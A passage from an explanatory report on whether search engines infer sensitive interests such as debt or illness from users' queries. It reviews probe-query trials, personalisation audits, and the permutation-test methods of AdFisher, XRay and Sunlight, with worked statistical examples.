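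For the woman with the debts, the page in front of her often matters most. Going by the Google figures, a colleague who glances at one result page has about a three-in-five chance of seeing adverts that a trained PRI estimator would connect with her topic. A colleague who watches her search for a quarter of an hour is almost certain to see some. But people may miss a pattern that the estimator finds from word counts, or notice a single advert for an insolvency firm that it would discount.

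### How quickly the adverts adapted

Mac Aonghusa and Leith used their test's mistakes to estimate how quickly each search engine learns. When the test misclassified a probe on Google, it usually classified the next one correctly, and a run of errors lasted 1.05 probes on average. On Bing, most runs lasted two probes, and the average was 1.77. Counting four ordinary queries per probe, they concluded that Google adapts to a new topic in about four queries and Bing in about seven.

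Their own totals suggest a smaller multiplier. The test data contained 3.3 ordinary queries per probe on Google and 2.9 on Bing, which would give about 3.4 queries for Google and 5.1 for Bing. The figures are rough with either multiplier because they leave out every session that the test classified correctly from the start. Also, if the next probe comes fourth, an engine that adapts after one query looks the same as one that adapts after three.

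More than 90% of first errors occurred at the first probe of a session, which the researchers describe as a lag after a change of topic. A simpler explanation may be that the session had not yet given the engine anything to learn. The London script printed as an example opens with the probe, before any query about London, so a miss at that point is not evidence of slow learning.

The successes at the first probe are harder to explain. If each session had five probes, the rise from 62% to 66% implies that the test recognised a sensitive topic on about 46% of first probes. If every 2014 session began with a probe, as every session did in the 2017 follow-up, the session's own queries can't explain those detections. Some trace of earlier sessions may have survived the clearing of cookies, or the adverts may have differed for reasons unrelated to the user. The paper doesn't analyse first probes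 separately.

This doesn't undo the main result, because even without the first probe, four probes with a 66% chance each would detect 98.7% of sessions if they were independent. But it is a reason to distrust the exact speeds, and a new trial should report the first probe as a baseline.

### Anonymous users

Logging out made little difference. For the anonymous user on Google, the test flagged every sensitive session and no control sessions, and it identified individual topics in 97% to 100% of cases.

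The Bing result is ambiguous because the columns of the published table add up to 100%, when the rows should. If the rows and columns were swapped by mistake, the test caught 83% of sensitive sessions and raised no false alarms. If the table is correct as printed, 83% of the sessions the test flagged were sensitive and 17% were control sessions. False detection rates for individual topics on Bing ranged from 0% to 25%, with the highest for London.

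These percentages come from few sessions. If the four users contributed equally, the anonymous user had at most about 19 control sessions on Google, so the absence of false alarms there is weak evidence. The detections are more persuasive because they recur across eleven topics. The anonymous user had no login and freshly cleared cookies, so the detections probably came from the session's queries rather than a stored profile.

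### Do clicks add anything?

To measure the effect of clicks, Mac Aonghusa and Leith ran every script once more with clicking turned off and compared the PRI scores. On Google, the scores of all eleven sensitive topics were higher with clicks, by 30% (bankruptcy) to 451% (prostate cancer). They concluded that Google was using clicks to learn.

The evidence for this is weak. The no-click data came from a single run of each script, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. A few pages with unusual adverts could have changed the averages a lot.

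A bigger problem is that the control topic's score rose by 233%, even though control sessions consist of unrelated popular queries and clicks in them can't confirm any single interest. If that rise is the background effect of clicking, only two of the eleven sensitive topics, diabetes and prostate cancer, exceeded it.

One likely cause is that the original formula adds up the contributions of all the adverts on a page. A page with two copies of the prostate advert from the earlier example would score 0.64 instead of 0.32, although the second copy provides no new information. Clicking could therefore raise every score just by increasing the number of adverts. In 2017 Mac Aonghusa and Leith described their earlier result as an increase of 60% to 450% "in the advert content", and noted that click patterns had changed the number of adverts on a page. More adverts alone can hardly explain a score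 five and a half times as high, unless the no-click pages had almost no adverts, which is possible because there were so few of those pages.

The program also behaved oddly after each simulated click, always leaving the page after five seconds. Sontag and colleagues usually counted a click as satisfied only after 30 seconds. An engine with a similar rule would have treated most of these clicks as signs of disappointment, so the experiment may as easily have missed a real effect of clicks as produced a false one. In later click trials, on Google alone, the researchers found no consistent effect.

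### Does the result still hold?

The trial tested two search engines in late 2014 from two virtual machines on a university network with about 9,000 users. Mac Aonghusa and Leith left out mobile phones, where they expected small screens and detailed location data to make targeting more intense. Both engines have since changed how they interpret queries and what they put on the page. The percentages are therefore historical measurements, not estimates of the current chance of exposure.

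No independent replication appears to have been published since 2020. The closest thing to one is an older study by the same team, *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, which describes scripts that ran every hour for six weeks. The 2017 version reports 21,861 probe queries on Google. It again found signs of learning for every sensitive topic, but their strength varied widely. Without clicks or added noise, median PDE, the team's measure of how far the evidence favours one topic over the alternatives, reached 68% for divorce but never passed 2% for payday loans. The 2014 test had detected both topics in at least 99% of Google sessions, so a detector can evidently identify a topic from adverts even when a user could still plausibly deny interest in it.

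*Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (Leith, 2026) tests a related question by recording the traffic between an iPhone and Apple's servers. A search for "gay dating apps" returned an advert for the dating app Hinge first, even though the user had not logged in and had turned location off. Searches for skin cancer and diabetes apps also returned adverts for matching products first. Leith objects that Apple uses sensitive searches for advertising without asking for consent. These adverts are contextual, though, and the study didn't follow the searches with a neutral query to see whether the topic persisted.

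*Google Search Advertising after Dobbs v. Jackson* (Mejova, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger collection of adverts. For almost a year from June 2022, the researchers sent 20 queries about abortion to Google every day from each of the 435 US congressional districts. The 1.39 million result pages contained 3.65 million adverts, or about 2.6 per page, so Google was still showing enough adverts beside a sensitive subject for a probe test to be practical. The mix of advertisers varied widely between states, and the number of adverts varied from day to day, even though no user's history was involved. This variation suggests that a new trial should run its sensitive and control sessions from the same place at the same time, which the 2014 trial did only roughly.

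*Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) comes closest to studying learning from behaviour. It gave automated browsers a short browsing history before they searched. However, it examined links, and the history came from website visits, not earlier queries.

Rerunning the 2014 trial would also help check Google's current promise never to tailor adverts to a person's health or sexual orientation. If the promise extends to queries typed a few minutes earlier, the adverts beside a probe should be the same as usual after a session on anorexia, diabetes, prostate cancer or homosexuality. Adverts for insolvency firms could still appear after a session on bankruptcy, since the promise doesn't cover that topic.

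## Do the ordinary search results change too, or only the adverts?

Ordinary results also differ from person to person, but audits attribute most of the difference they can explain to users' locations rather than their past searches. Long-term history had little measurable effect in several of the main studies. The clearest exception concerns websites a user already visits, rather than topics that interest her.

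Researchers designed many of these audits to test the "filter bubble", the activist Eli Pariser's theory that personalised search shows people only what they already agree with. They therefore often chose queries about politics and news, and mostly ignored adverts.

### Comparing identical accounts

If the woman with the debts and her neighbour both search for "help and advice" and get different links, her earlier searches are only one possible cause. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017; extended from a 2013 paper) lists others: the routine updates described earlier, the engine placing the two people in different areas, or a trial of a new ranking that includes only one of them.

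Their solution is to duplicate one of the accounts. To test whether gender matters, for example, they created accounts marked "male", "female" and "other", plus a second "female" account. All four sent the same queries at the same moment from neighbouring network addresses. Because the two female accounts were identical, any difference between their results must be noise. A difference between the male and female accounts is evidence of personalisation only if it is larger than this noise.

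The researchers also had to stop one search from affecting the next. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google included results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. When they searched for "test" and then "touring", the results included pages on Turing tests, and only seven of the ten links matched those from a fresh search for "touring". The effect disappeared after ten minutes. It occurred with and without a Google account, but not on Bing.

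Session context changed the ordinary results here, and three links in ten is a larger change than the test accounts' histories or locations typically produced. Hannák and colleagues treated this effect as contamination and waited 11 minutes between searches to remove it, so their other results don't show how an engine uses a query typed five minutes earlier.

### Measuring overlap and order

Two result pages can differ in the links they contain and in the order of those links. These invented pages for "help and advice" differ in both ways.

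| Position | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt charity | Forum |
| 2 | Government guide | Debt charity |
| 3 | Forum | Government guide |
| 4 | Bank | Bank |
| 5 | Newspaper | Insolvency firm |

The Jaccard index measures overlap. It divides the number of links the pages share by the number of different links on the two pages together:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

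Kendall's tau measures order. The four shared links form six pairs. Four pairs appear in the same order on both pages, while the forum has overtaken both the charity and the government guide:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Both measures equal 1 for identical pages. *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (2015) uses an alternative, edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. The distance here is 3.

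If two pages of ten links differ by a single link, they have nine of eleven distinct links in common, so their Jaccard index is 0.82, not the 0.9 one might expect.

### Real users and test accounts

Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, who let a web page run 80 searches from their accounts. Two fresh accounts ran each search at the same time. On Google, the link in a given position differed between a user and a fresh account 11.7 percentage points more often than between the two fresh accounts. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. Two links that swapped places counted as two differences.

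Much of the Google figure came from location. All the searches passed through the researchers' server, which hid the users' locations, but Google still showed different users shops in different places. It had presumably stored their locations, so this is evidence that Google keeps a lasting profile, but not that it had learned a sensitive interest.

Some of the 11.7 points may come from the set-up, because the users' searches went over an unencrypted connection and the fresh accounts' searches over an encrypted one. In a pilot test, this mismatch reduced the average Jaccard index from 0.998 to 0.95. The mismatch may also have hidden some personalisation, because Google switched off certain kinds for unencrypted searches.

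The researchers then built test accounts to find out which traits mattered. Most of these experiments ran for 30 days with 120 standard queries a day.

| What differed | What the Google accounts did | Effect on Google's links |
|---|---|---|
| Login and cookies | Logged in, logged out or cleared cookies | Same links, slightly different order |
| Location | Searched from ten US states | Average Jaccard index of 0.91 |
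| Stated age or gender | Gave different profile details | None above noise |
| Search history | Made 100 searches a day typical of one demographic group | None above noise |
| Click history | Made the same searches and clicked matching results | None above noise |
| Browsing history | Visited pages on 50 sites a day typical of one group | None above noise |
| A favourite news site | Made 24 news searches a day and clicked only that site | Close to none |

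Hannák and colleagues describe the location effect as about one different link per page, but an index of 0.91 is closer to one different link for every two pages. They also report values of 2.12 and 1.94 for Kendall's tau, which cannot exceed 1, so these are probably edit distances.

The history results surprised the researchers, who suggested that Google might use past searches only within the ten-minute window. They added that they "cannot claim the absence of personalization", because they had tested only some traits and queries.

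The study's choice of queries seriously limits what it can show about sensitive interests. Health queries such as "what is gout" and "what is lupus" were among the least personalised on Google, but they already name the illness, so the engine has little left to infer. A more direct test would build up a history of searches about lupus, wait, and then send an ambiguous query such as "symptoms and causes". The study's demographic histories were also broad. Searching for sites popular with people over 65 gives an engine much weaker evidence than repeatedly searching for bankruptcy.

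### Later audits with real users

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, compared the results each person got in a normal browser window with those they got in a private one. They recruited 187 Americans in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and installed a browser extension that sent each political query from both windows at the same time. The windows had the same location and recent searches, so any differences in the results came mainly from the person's cookies and account.

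The study compared the pages using rank-biased overlap, which looks at the links shared by the top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives more weight to differences near the top. Personalisation was "relatively low". It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for others, but did not differ by political party. The study had no second private window to measure noise, so even the low score may include some random variation.

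*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) uses far more data, collected from more than 1,500 volunteers in the five weeks before Germany's 2017 federal election. A browser plug-in searched for the names of seven parties and nine politicians every four hours and sent back the results. When two volunteers' results for the same politician at the same time were compared, they shared an average of between 7.2 and 8.1 of about nine links. For parties, they shared between 4.7 and 7.0.

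Links to local party branches account for much of the gap. The results of two people searching for the Greens differed by 3.1 links on average, but by only 1.0 after the researchers removed branch websites. Some of the most unusual results pages seemed to come from people who had set Google to another language. The project had no identical accounts to compare, so the remaining differences include noise as well as any personalisation.

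Comparisons without such controls can look much more alarming. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites earlier work in which personalised and unpersonalised searches shared only 53% of their results. That work used the search service Startpage and the anonymity network Tor to remove personalisation, but these can also change the user's apparent location. Axios' *Google search results vary widely by user, new study says* (2018) reported that volunteers recruited by DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, got different links for the same political queries. According to Bach (2018), Google replied that such differences have ordinary causes such as location, and that it also uses recent searches when a query is ambiguous. That use of recent searches is a privacy concern even if it creates no filter bubble.

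A more recent Australian project also found largely uniform results. *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) describes 4.85 million result pages that nearly 1,000 people donated over ten months in 2021 and 2022. For the then prime minister's name, the average similarity between pages in one month was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences again had ordinary causes. For example, a search for "vaccine" brought up vaccination centres near the user.

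### Longer histories

Thirty days of scripted searching may be too little for an engine that learns slowly. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) describes a longer experiment, which ran 150 automated users in 25 US cities from October 2020 to February 2021. The users never logged in, but each kept a distinct browser identity and built up a history of visits and searches. Two thirds of them behaved as partisans, making three to nine partisan searches a day.

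All the users sent the same election queries every day. A typical pair of users had about six of eight websites in common, though this figure includes pairs in different cities. The more often a user had visited its favourite sites, the more of them Google put on the first page. Hannák and colleagues had found no such effect for clicks on a favourite news site. The longer history, the direct visits or changes to Google in the intervening years could explain the difference.

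The researchers then looked only at sites that were not among a user's favourites. Google did not show conservatives more conservative sites they had never visited, as it might have done if it had inferred their politics. The city's politics affected the results, mainly through local news sites, but the user's own politics did not.

If the woman with the debts visits a debt charity's site every week and it moves up her results, Google may have learned only that she likes that site. Only a rise in debt pages she has never opened would show that it had learned the topic. Months of partisan searching did not produce a similar rise in unvisited political pages, which is good evidence against strong tailoring of links by interest. It is weaker evidence about debt, since an engine may be more cautious about tailoring election news than financial advice.

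Even a short browsing history can change the ordinary results. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, automated browsers visited 20 news pages before searching for topics connected with the Israel-Palestine conflict, and these visits influenced Google's results. Browsers without a history searched at the same time, which helped the researchers rule out changes over time as the cause.

### Why adverts can change when links do not

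In the 2014 trial, the text of Google's adverts changed far more from one probe to the next than the text of its links did. These audits do not contradict that, because neither could have found changes in adverts. Hannák and colleagues compared the main links, and Krafft and colleagues did not collect adverts.

A weak guess can also change the advert without changing the order of the links. Suppose a general advice page scores 10 for relevance to "help and advice", while a debt charity's page scores 6. If the engine's guess about the woman multiplies the charity's score by 1.5, it rises to 9 and the charity's page stays below the advice page. Ordinary links have no bids, but in the earlier auction example the insolvency firm bid so high that a weak guess was enough for its advert to win.

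The Jaccard index exaggerates the contrast between adverts and ordinary results because there are fewer adverts, so each change counts for more. Replacing one of two adverts gives an index of 0.33, while replacing one of ten links gives 0.82.

### What unchanged links leave open

A search engine can keep a profile of a user without the profile affecting a particular results page. Signed-in Google users can check whether personalisation changed a page by clicking "Try without" at the foot of a personalised page to see the results without it. Google says the two versions may look the same because the effect was too small to change the results.

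Averages can hide effects too. In Bennett and colleagues' research system, personalisation changed the measured quality of the ranking for only about 9% of queries, even with all the data. If it replaced one link in ten on those pages and none elsewhere, the average Jaccard index would still be 0.98. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found that changing an account's age, gender or location on the social network X had almost no effect on average, because the effects on different kinds of user went in opposite directions. They argue that scripted accounts often behave too predictably to stand in for real people.

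A user's profile may also affect which sources an AI agent cites after the search results are ranked. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave AI agents fixed search results and varied only what they remembered about the user. When that memory included a preference for a publisher, the publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Because the search results were the same, an audit of the links alone would have found no difference.

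Search results differ less from person to person than people feared, at least for the political and general queries that researchers have tested most. There is much less evidence about sensitive interests, partly for an ethical reason. Bruns and colleagues avoided controversial search terms because their plug-in would have added them to volunteers' search histories. The project's second phase, which began in 2024, uses artificial personas instead.

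## Does a change in adverts prove that the engine learned about the user?

A changed advert proves little on its own, because result pages change for many reasons unrelated to the person searching. To show that the searches by the woman with the debts caused the change, a tester needs comparison browsers that differ from hers only in the searches made on them, and a way to work out how often chance would produce the same difference in adverts.

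### Other reasons for a changed page

Adverts change quickly even when a browser does nothing new. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) opened the same page of the Chicago Tribune's website in two browsers and reloaded it 200 times at one-minute intervals. Each browser saw certain Google adverts for a while and then switched to others. The researchers suggest that Google may move users between pools of adverts.

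Adverts can also change during the day as advertisers use up their daily budgets. Two browsers can get different pages because of their location, the server that handles the request or an experiment the search company is running.

Test browsers can affect which adverts other test browsers see. Tschantz and colleagues had a browser visit car websites and then collect adverts from the Times of India, sometimes alone and sometimes while seven other browsers also collected adverts there. In all four comparisons, the browser saw a wider range of adverts when it ran alone. In one, it saw 37 different adverts alone and 25 when the others were running.

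The last rival explanation is that the engine carries over the previous query. It might combine "help and advice" with "clear your debts", typed just before, much as Google mixed "hawaii" into a search for a clothing chain. This uses the woman's data, but her debts no longer affect the adverts once she has searched for something else.

### What the 2014 trial rules out

Mac Aonghusa and Leith's design addresses several of these explanations. The control run of random popular queries makes it unlikely that the probes attract sensitive adverts on their own. All the sessions came from one university network, so location can't explain why debt sessions and diabetes sessions drew different adverts. Company experiments and differences between servers probably varied without regard to topic, so they would add noise to the results but wouldn't make the adverts match each session's topic. Interference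 between sessions would mostly add noise too, since traces of a diabetes session would make a later divorce session look less like divorce.

The effect of time of day is harder to rule out. If one machine ran all twelve scripts in turn, the twenty-minute gaps between runs would alone take 3 hours and 40 minutes, and a script with a fixed place in the order would always run at about the same hour. Mac Aonghusa and Leith don't mention shuffling the scripts, which would have been easy. Because their training data came from the same campaign, the estimator could have learned to recognise adverts shown at a particular time instead of adverts related to a topic. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers checked some sessions by hand and found that the adverts changed markedly within a session, which was too short for the time of day to matter much.

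The trial is therefore good evidence that adverts depend on the session, but it can't show whether they also depend on a stored profile. The companies could have kept a history for each of the three registered accounts on their servers, even though the cookies were wiped. But each account ran all twelve scripts, so each history would have held the same mixture of illness, debt and gambling. A steady profile would have influenced every session, including the ordinary ones that set the band for "other", so its effect would have become part of the baseline. For the same reason, the clean control run is weak evidence against a profile.

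The trial also cannot show whether the engine accumulated evidence over a session or only carried over a single query. Every ordinary query in a sensitive script concerned the topic, so every probe after the first came soon after a query on the topic. An engine that retained only that query could have produced the same adverts.

### A test to separate session from profile

A new trial could distinguish between these possibilities by changing what happens between the last debt query and the probe. One group of browsers would search for information about debt for two weeks, while a comparison group searched just as often for something harmless, such as gardening. Each browser would then send one probe under one of four randomly assigned conditions. The table shows when debt adverts should appear, depending on what the engine uses.

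| When the browser sends the probe | Last query only | Current session | Record tied to the browser | Record tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after a debt query | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After five unrelated queries in the same session | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The next day, with cookies intact | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The next day, with cookies cleared and the user logged in again | No | No | No | Yes |

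Each browser should send only one probe, because an earlier probe would become part of the search history when a later one is sent. Waiting a day should be enough for the session to end, since Hannák and colleagues found that a search on Google affected the links returned for later searches for only ten minutes.

The searching lasts two weeks because a profile can form slowly. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit websites popular with women and another visit websites popular with men. Google's settings page didn't list a gender for either browser until they had been running for about 30 hours.

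The browsers shouldn't click on any results in the main version of this trial. Visiting a debt website could put a browser on that site's remarketing list, as in the Canadian sleep-apnoea case, and the visit would then cause the advert instead of the queries. Another group of browsers could have personalised adverts turned off. Google doesn't count the use of recent searches as personalisation, so turning it off should remove the next-day effect but not the effect within a session.

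### Random assignment and the permutation test

Tschantz and colleagues set out a general method for experiments like this. They prove that no black-box test can establish with certainty that a system used a piece of data, because a system that ignored the queries could have produced any pages a tester collects. For example, the browsers that searched on debt might have been about to see insolvency adverts anyway. But a tester can make such a coincidence unlikely and calculate how unlikely it is.

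Suppose a tester starts ten fresh browsers at the same moment on the same machine, then randomly assigns five to search for debt and five to search for gardening. The tester can't control which server answers each browser or which of the company's experiments it falls into, but because the assignment is random, neither is systematically related to the searches.

The tester then needs a test statistic, a single number that should be large if the searches affected the adverts. A simple choice is the number of debt adverts that the five treated browsers received minus the number that the other five received. In this invented example, the treated browsers received 6, 5, 4, 4 and 2 debt adverts, and the others received 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The totals are 21 and 5, so the statistic is 16.

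A permutation test compares this 16 with the values that other draws would have given. If the searches had no effect, each browser would have seen the same adverts whichever group it was in. The tester can therefore keep the ten counts fixed and reshuffle the labels. The number of ways to choose five browsers from ten is

$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

Only two of these labellings give a difference of at least 16. One is the real labelling, and the other swaps the treated browser that saw two debt adverts with the untreated browser that saw three. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the searches had no effect, is

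$$p = \frac{\text{labellings with a difference of 16 or more}}{\text{all labellings}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.008$$

If every treated browser had seen more debt adverts than every untreated one, only the real labelling would produce a difference that large, and the p-value would be 1/252, or about 0.004. That is the minimum for a one-sided test with ten browsers split this way. For a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, the minimum is 2/252. Tschantz and colleagues point out that with only three browsers, as in Guha and colleagues' study, the p-value can't fall below about 0.17, so even a dramatic difference could be luck.

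Tschantz and colleagues tested the method with an interest in cars. In each of 20 experiments, five browsers visited car websites while five waited, and then all ten tried to collect 50 Google text adverts each from the Times of India. When the researchers counted the adverts containing words such as "car" or "bmw", the p-value was below 0.05 in 18 experiments, and in 13 of those it was 1/252, the lowest possible value. When they counted only how many browsers saw any such advert, no experiment gave a significant result, presumably because most browsers saw at least one.

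The choice of statistic is therefore important, and a tester should make it before looking at the results, perhaps using a pilot study. Trying several statistics and reporting the best would make a low p-value more likely to arise by chance.

### Why 500 adverts are not 500 observations

The draw assigned ten browsers, so collecting 50 adverts from each does not give 500 independent observations. Adverts in the same browser tend to resemble each other because they may come from the same pool. Suppose the searches have no effect, but one treated browser draws from a pool full of debt adverts. It sees 20 of them, and the other nine browsers see none. A tester who treated all 500 adverts as separate observations could mistake this for an effect of the searches.

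A standard chi-squared test treats each advert as independent. For 20 debt adverts out of 250 compared with 0 out of 250, it gives a p-value of about 0.000005, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.5, because the unusual browser is in the treated group in half of the 252 labellings.

False alarms also occur with real adverts. Tschantz and colleagues reran their car experiments without sending any browser to a car website, so every significant difference was a false alarm. Each version of the permutation test produced one false alarm in 20 attempts, about the number expected at the 5% level, while the chi-squared test produced 12.

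The permutation test also remains valid when browsers affect each other. If searching on debt changes no adverts, it can't change them through a neighbouring browser either, so reshuffling the labels is still fair. A low p-value then shows that the searches changed some adverts, although some of the change may have spread to the untreated browsers. By the same reasoning, the sample size in a probe-query trial is the number of browsers or sessions. Sending five probes in one session gives a fuller picture of that session but still counts as one observation.

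### AdFisher and the empty settings page

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) scaled up this method with a tool called AdFisher. Their equipment could run only ten browsers at a time, so they ran 100 blocks of ten. They randomly assigned browsers to groups and reshuffled the group labels within each block, so they never compared browsers that had run at different times.

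In an experiment from May 2014, half of the browsers in each block visited the top 100 websites on substance abuse, as listed by the web-traffic company Alexa, while the other half waited. All of them then collected Google's text adverts from the Times of India. The researchers trained a classifier on the adverts from 900 browsers to guess which group a browser belonged to, instead of choosing keywords. The test statistic was the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 browsers, which was 81%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

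The main difference between the treated and control browsers was adverts for Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre. These appeared 3,309 times in the treated group, or 16% of its adverts, and never in the control group. Google's Ad Settings page was supposed to show users the interests Google had inferred about them, but it listed none for any of the 500 treated browsers.

Datta and colleagues ran eight experiments on whether the settings page reflected the changes in adverts.

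| Websites visited | Adverts collected from | Accuracy | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | Times of India, May | 81% | 0.0000053 | 0.0000424 |
| Substance abuse | Times of India, July | 98% | 0.0000053 | 0.0000371 |
| Substance abuse, after ten popular sites | Times of India, July | 65% | 0.0000053 | 0.0000318 |
| Disability | Times of India, May | 75% | 0.0000053 | 0.0000265 |
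| Substance abuse | The Guardian, July | 62% | 0.0075 | 0.03 |
| Mental disorders | Times of India, May | 59% | 0.053 | 0.159 |
| Infertility | Times of India, May | 57% | 0.11 | – |
| Adult websites | Times of India, May | 52% | 0.42 | – |

There were too many possible labellings to check, so the researchers sampled a million and reported a cautious upper limit on the p-value. That limit is 0.0000053 whenever none of the sampled labellings does as well as the real one, which is why the same value appears four times.

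The last column corrects for running eight experiments, since more experiments mean more chances of a fluke. The Holm-Bonferroni method sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by eight, the next by seven and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Five of the eight results remain significant after this correction. In the disability experiment, the settings page changed, but none of the interests it listed related directly to disability.

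The browsers in these experiments visited websites rather than searching, and the adverts appeared on news sites rather than result pages, so the experiments don't show that a sensitive query changes the adverts beside a later one. Nor do they show that Google inferred a drug problem. Datta and colleagues suspect remarketing, because Watershed's website was among the 100 that the browsers visited. Google may have stored only that a browser had visited that site. Even that record would matter on a shared computer, and the user couldn't have learned of it from the settings page.

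The control group is a weakness because it visited no sites, so the classifier could have detected the effects of browsing in general. This is less of a worry because Watershed's adverts were still the best clue to the treated group in the version where every browser first visited ten popular sites. Sending the control browsers to 100 sites on an unrelated topic would have been a better test.

### Tracing an advert to a particular input

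AdFisher tests one suspected cause at a time, but a real history may contain hundreds of queries. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to test many inputs together. The researchers worked mostly with Gmail, which then chose adverts based on the content of users' emails. They created extra accounts, put a different random selection of emails in each, and recorded which accounts saw which adverts. If accounts that see an advert nearly always contain a particular email about debt, and accounts without that email almost never see the advert, the email is probably the cause.

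XRay scores each email by how well it would explain the pattern:

$$L = p_{\text{in}}^{\,a}\,(1-p_{\text{in}})^{\,b}\,p_{\text{out}}^{\,c}\,(1-p_{\text{out}})^{\,d}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the probability that an account containing the targeted email sees the advert at least once, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same probability for an account without it. Of the accounts that contain the email, $a$ saw the advert and $b$ didn't. Of those without it, $c$ saw the advert and $d$ didn't.

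In an invented example, four of eight accounts contain an email about debt, and an advert appears in three of those four and nowhere else. With XRay's starting values of 0.7 for $p_{\text{in}}$ and 0.01 for $p_{\text{out}}$, the debt email scores $0.7^3 \times 0.3 \times 0.99^4$, or about 0.099. An email about a wedding is also in four accounts, but the advert appears in only two of them, so it scores $0.7^2 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^3$, or about 0.0004. The pattern is therefore about 230 times more likely if the advert targets the debt email than if it targets the wedding email. XRay also scores the possibility that the advert targets none of the emails, and re-estimates the probabilities as it gathers data.

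The number of accounts needed grows slowly with the number of emails. In the Gmail tests, it rose from 8 accounts for 2 emails to 21 accounts for 51 emails. To test XRay on adverts whose targeting they already knew, the researchers bought adverts aimed at four unusual keywords, including "falconry" and "steampunk". XRay matched all four to the right emails.

XRay can also separate contextual adverts, which are matched to the open email, from adverts based on other emails in the account. An advert offering to stop harassment by creditors appeared mostly while the debt email was open, in 256 of 373 showings. An advert for credit cards appeared beside that email in only 151 of 2,358 showings, yet all nine accounts that saw it contained the email. Gmail seemed to be using the debt email to choose adverts beside other messages, much as a search engine might use an earlier query to choose later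 adverts.

XRay gives no measure of confidence in individual findings, but the same research group added one in its next system, *Sunlight*. Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues split the accounts at random into a training set and a test set. They used the training set to propose explanations, such as "this advert goes to accounts with the debt email", and the test set to check them, because the data that suggested a pattern can't fairly confirm it.

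Their p-values rest on the random placement of the emails. If each account has a 20% chance of receiving the debt email, and ten test accounts see an advert, about two of them should contain the email by chance. If eight do, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=8}^{10} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\, 0.8^{\,10-i} \approx 0.00008$$

This looks convincing for a single advert, but Sunlight tests thousands. If it tested 1,000 explanations and all were false, about 50 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Suppose the p-value above is the 100th smallest of 1,000. Holm-Bonferroni would multiply it by 901, giving about 0.07, so the finding would no longer be significant at the 0.05 level.

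Sunlight's default is a milder method, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. Holm-Bonferroni limits the risk of reporting even one false finding to 5%, whereas Benjamini-Yekutieli aims to keep the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%. It is more lenient when many other explanations have equally low p-values. In this example the adjusted value would be at most

$$0.00008 \times \frac{1000}{100} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 0.006$$

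and the finding would pass.

Lecuyer and colleagues put more than 300 emails in 119 Gmail accounts and collected adverts for 33 days in late 2014, until Google stopped showing the adverts. Of 19,543 different adverts, 2,890 passed the test for targeting. Some of these adverts targeted emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble, although Google said on a help page that Gmail adverts would not use such information. No adverts passed the test for other sensitive topics, such as fatal diseases.

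Sunlight's stricter standard makes it miss more real cases than XRay. Amazon and YouTube tell users why they recommend a product or video, so the researchers could check Sunlight's and XRay's answers against those explanations. Every explanation Sunlight accepted was correct, but it found only 46% of the true explanations on Amazon and 52% on YouTube. XRay found 78% and 68%, but some of its answers were wrong. Sunlight also assumes that each account's adverts are independent of the other accounts' adverts, an assumption that AdFisher's permutation test does not make.

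A tester could use the same approach on a search engine by giving each session a random selection of sensitive queries. The tester would also have to randomize their order, because engines can give recent queries more weight.

### What these tests can't show

An engine may have learned something about the user even when the test result isn't significant. Tschantz and colleagues note that to prove there was no effect, a tester would have to try every test statistic on every possible sequence of inputs. An engine might store the woman's interest in debt but never use it in a way a tester can see. It might also detect ten similar browsers at one network address and show them all the same adverts.

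An effect can also disappear because an advertiser changes its plans. In May 2014, Datta and colleagues set the gender to male in half their browsers and to female in the other half, then had all of them visit job websites. A career-coaching firm's adverts for jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group. In July the adverts appeared only 48 times, always to the male group, and the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant. The firm had probably cut back its campaign, so the change is poor evidence of whether Google still used gender.

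A significant result doesn't identify who did the learning, because the experiment tests the search engine and its advertisers together. If browsers with a debt-related history see more insolvency adverts the next day, the engine may have raised its estimate of how likely they are to click, or an insolvency firm may have recognised them from its own visitor list and bid more. Lecuyer and colleagues say their method also can't distinguish an advertiser's deliberate choice from an algorithm that found a pattern in past clicks.

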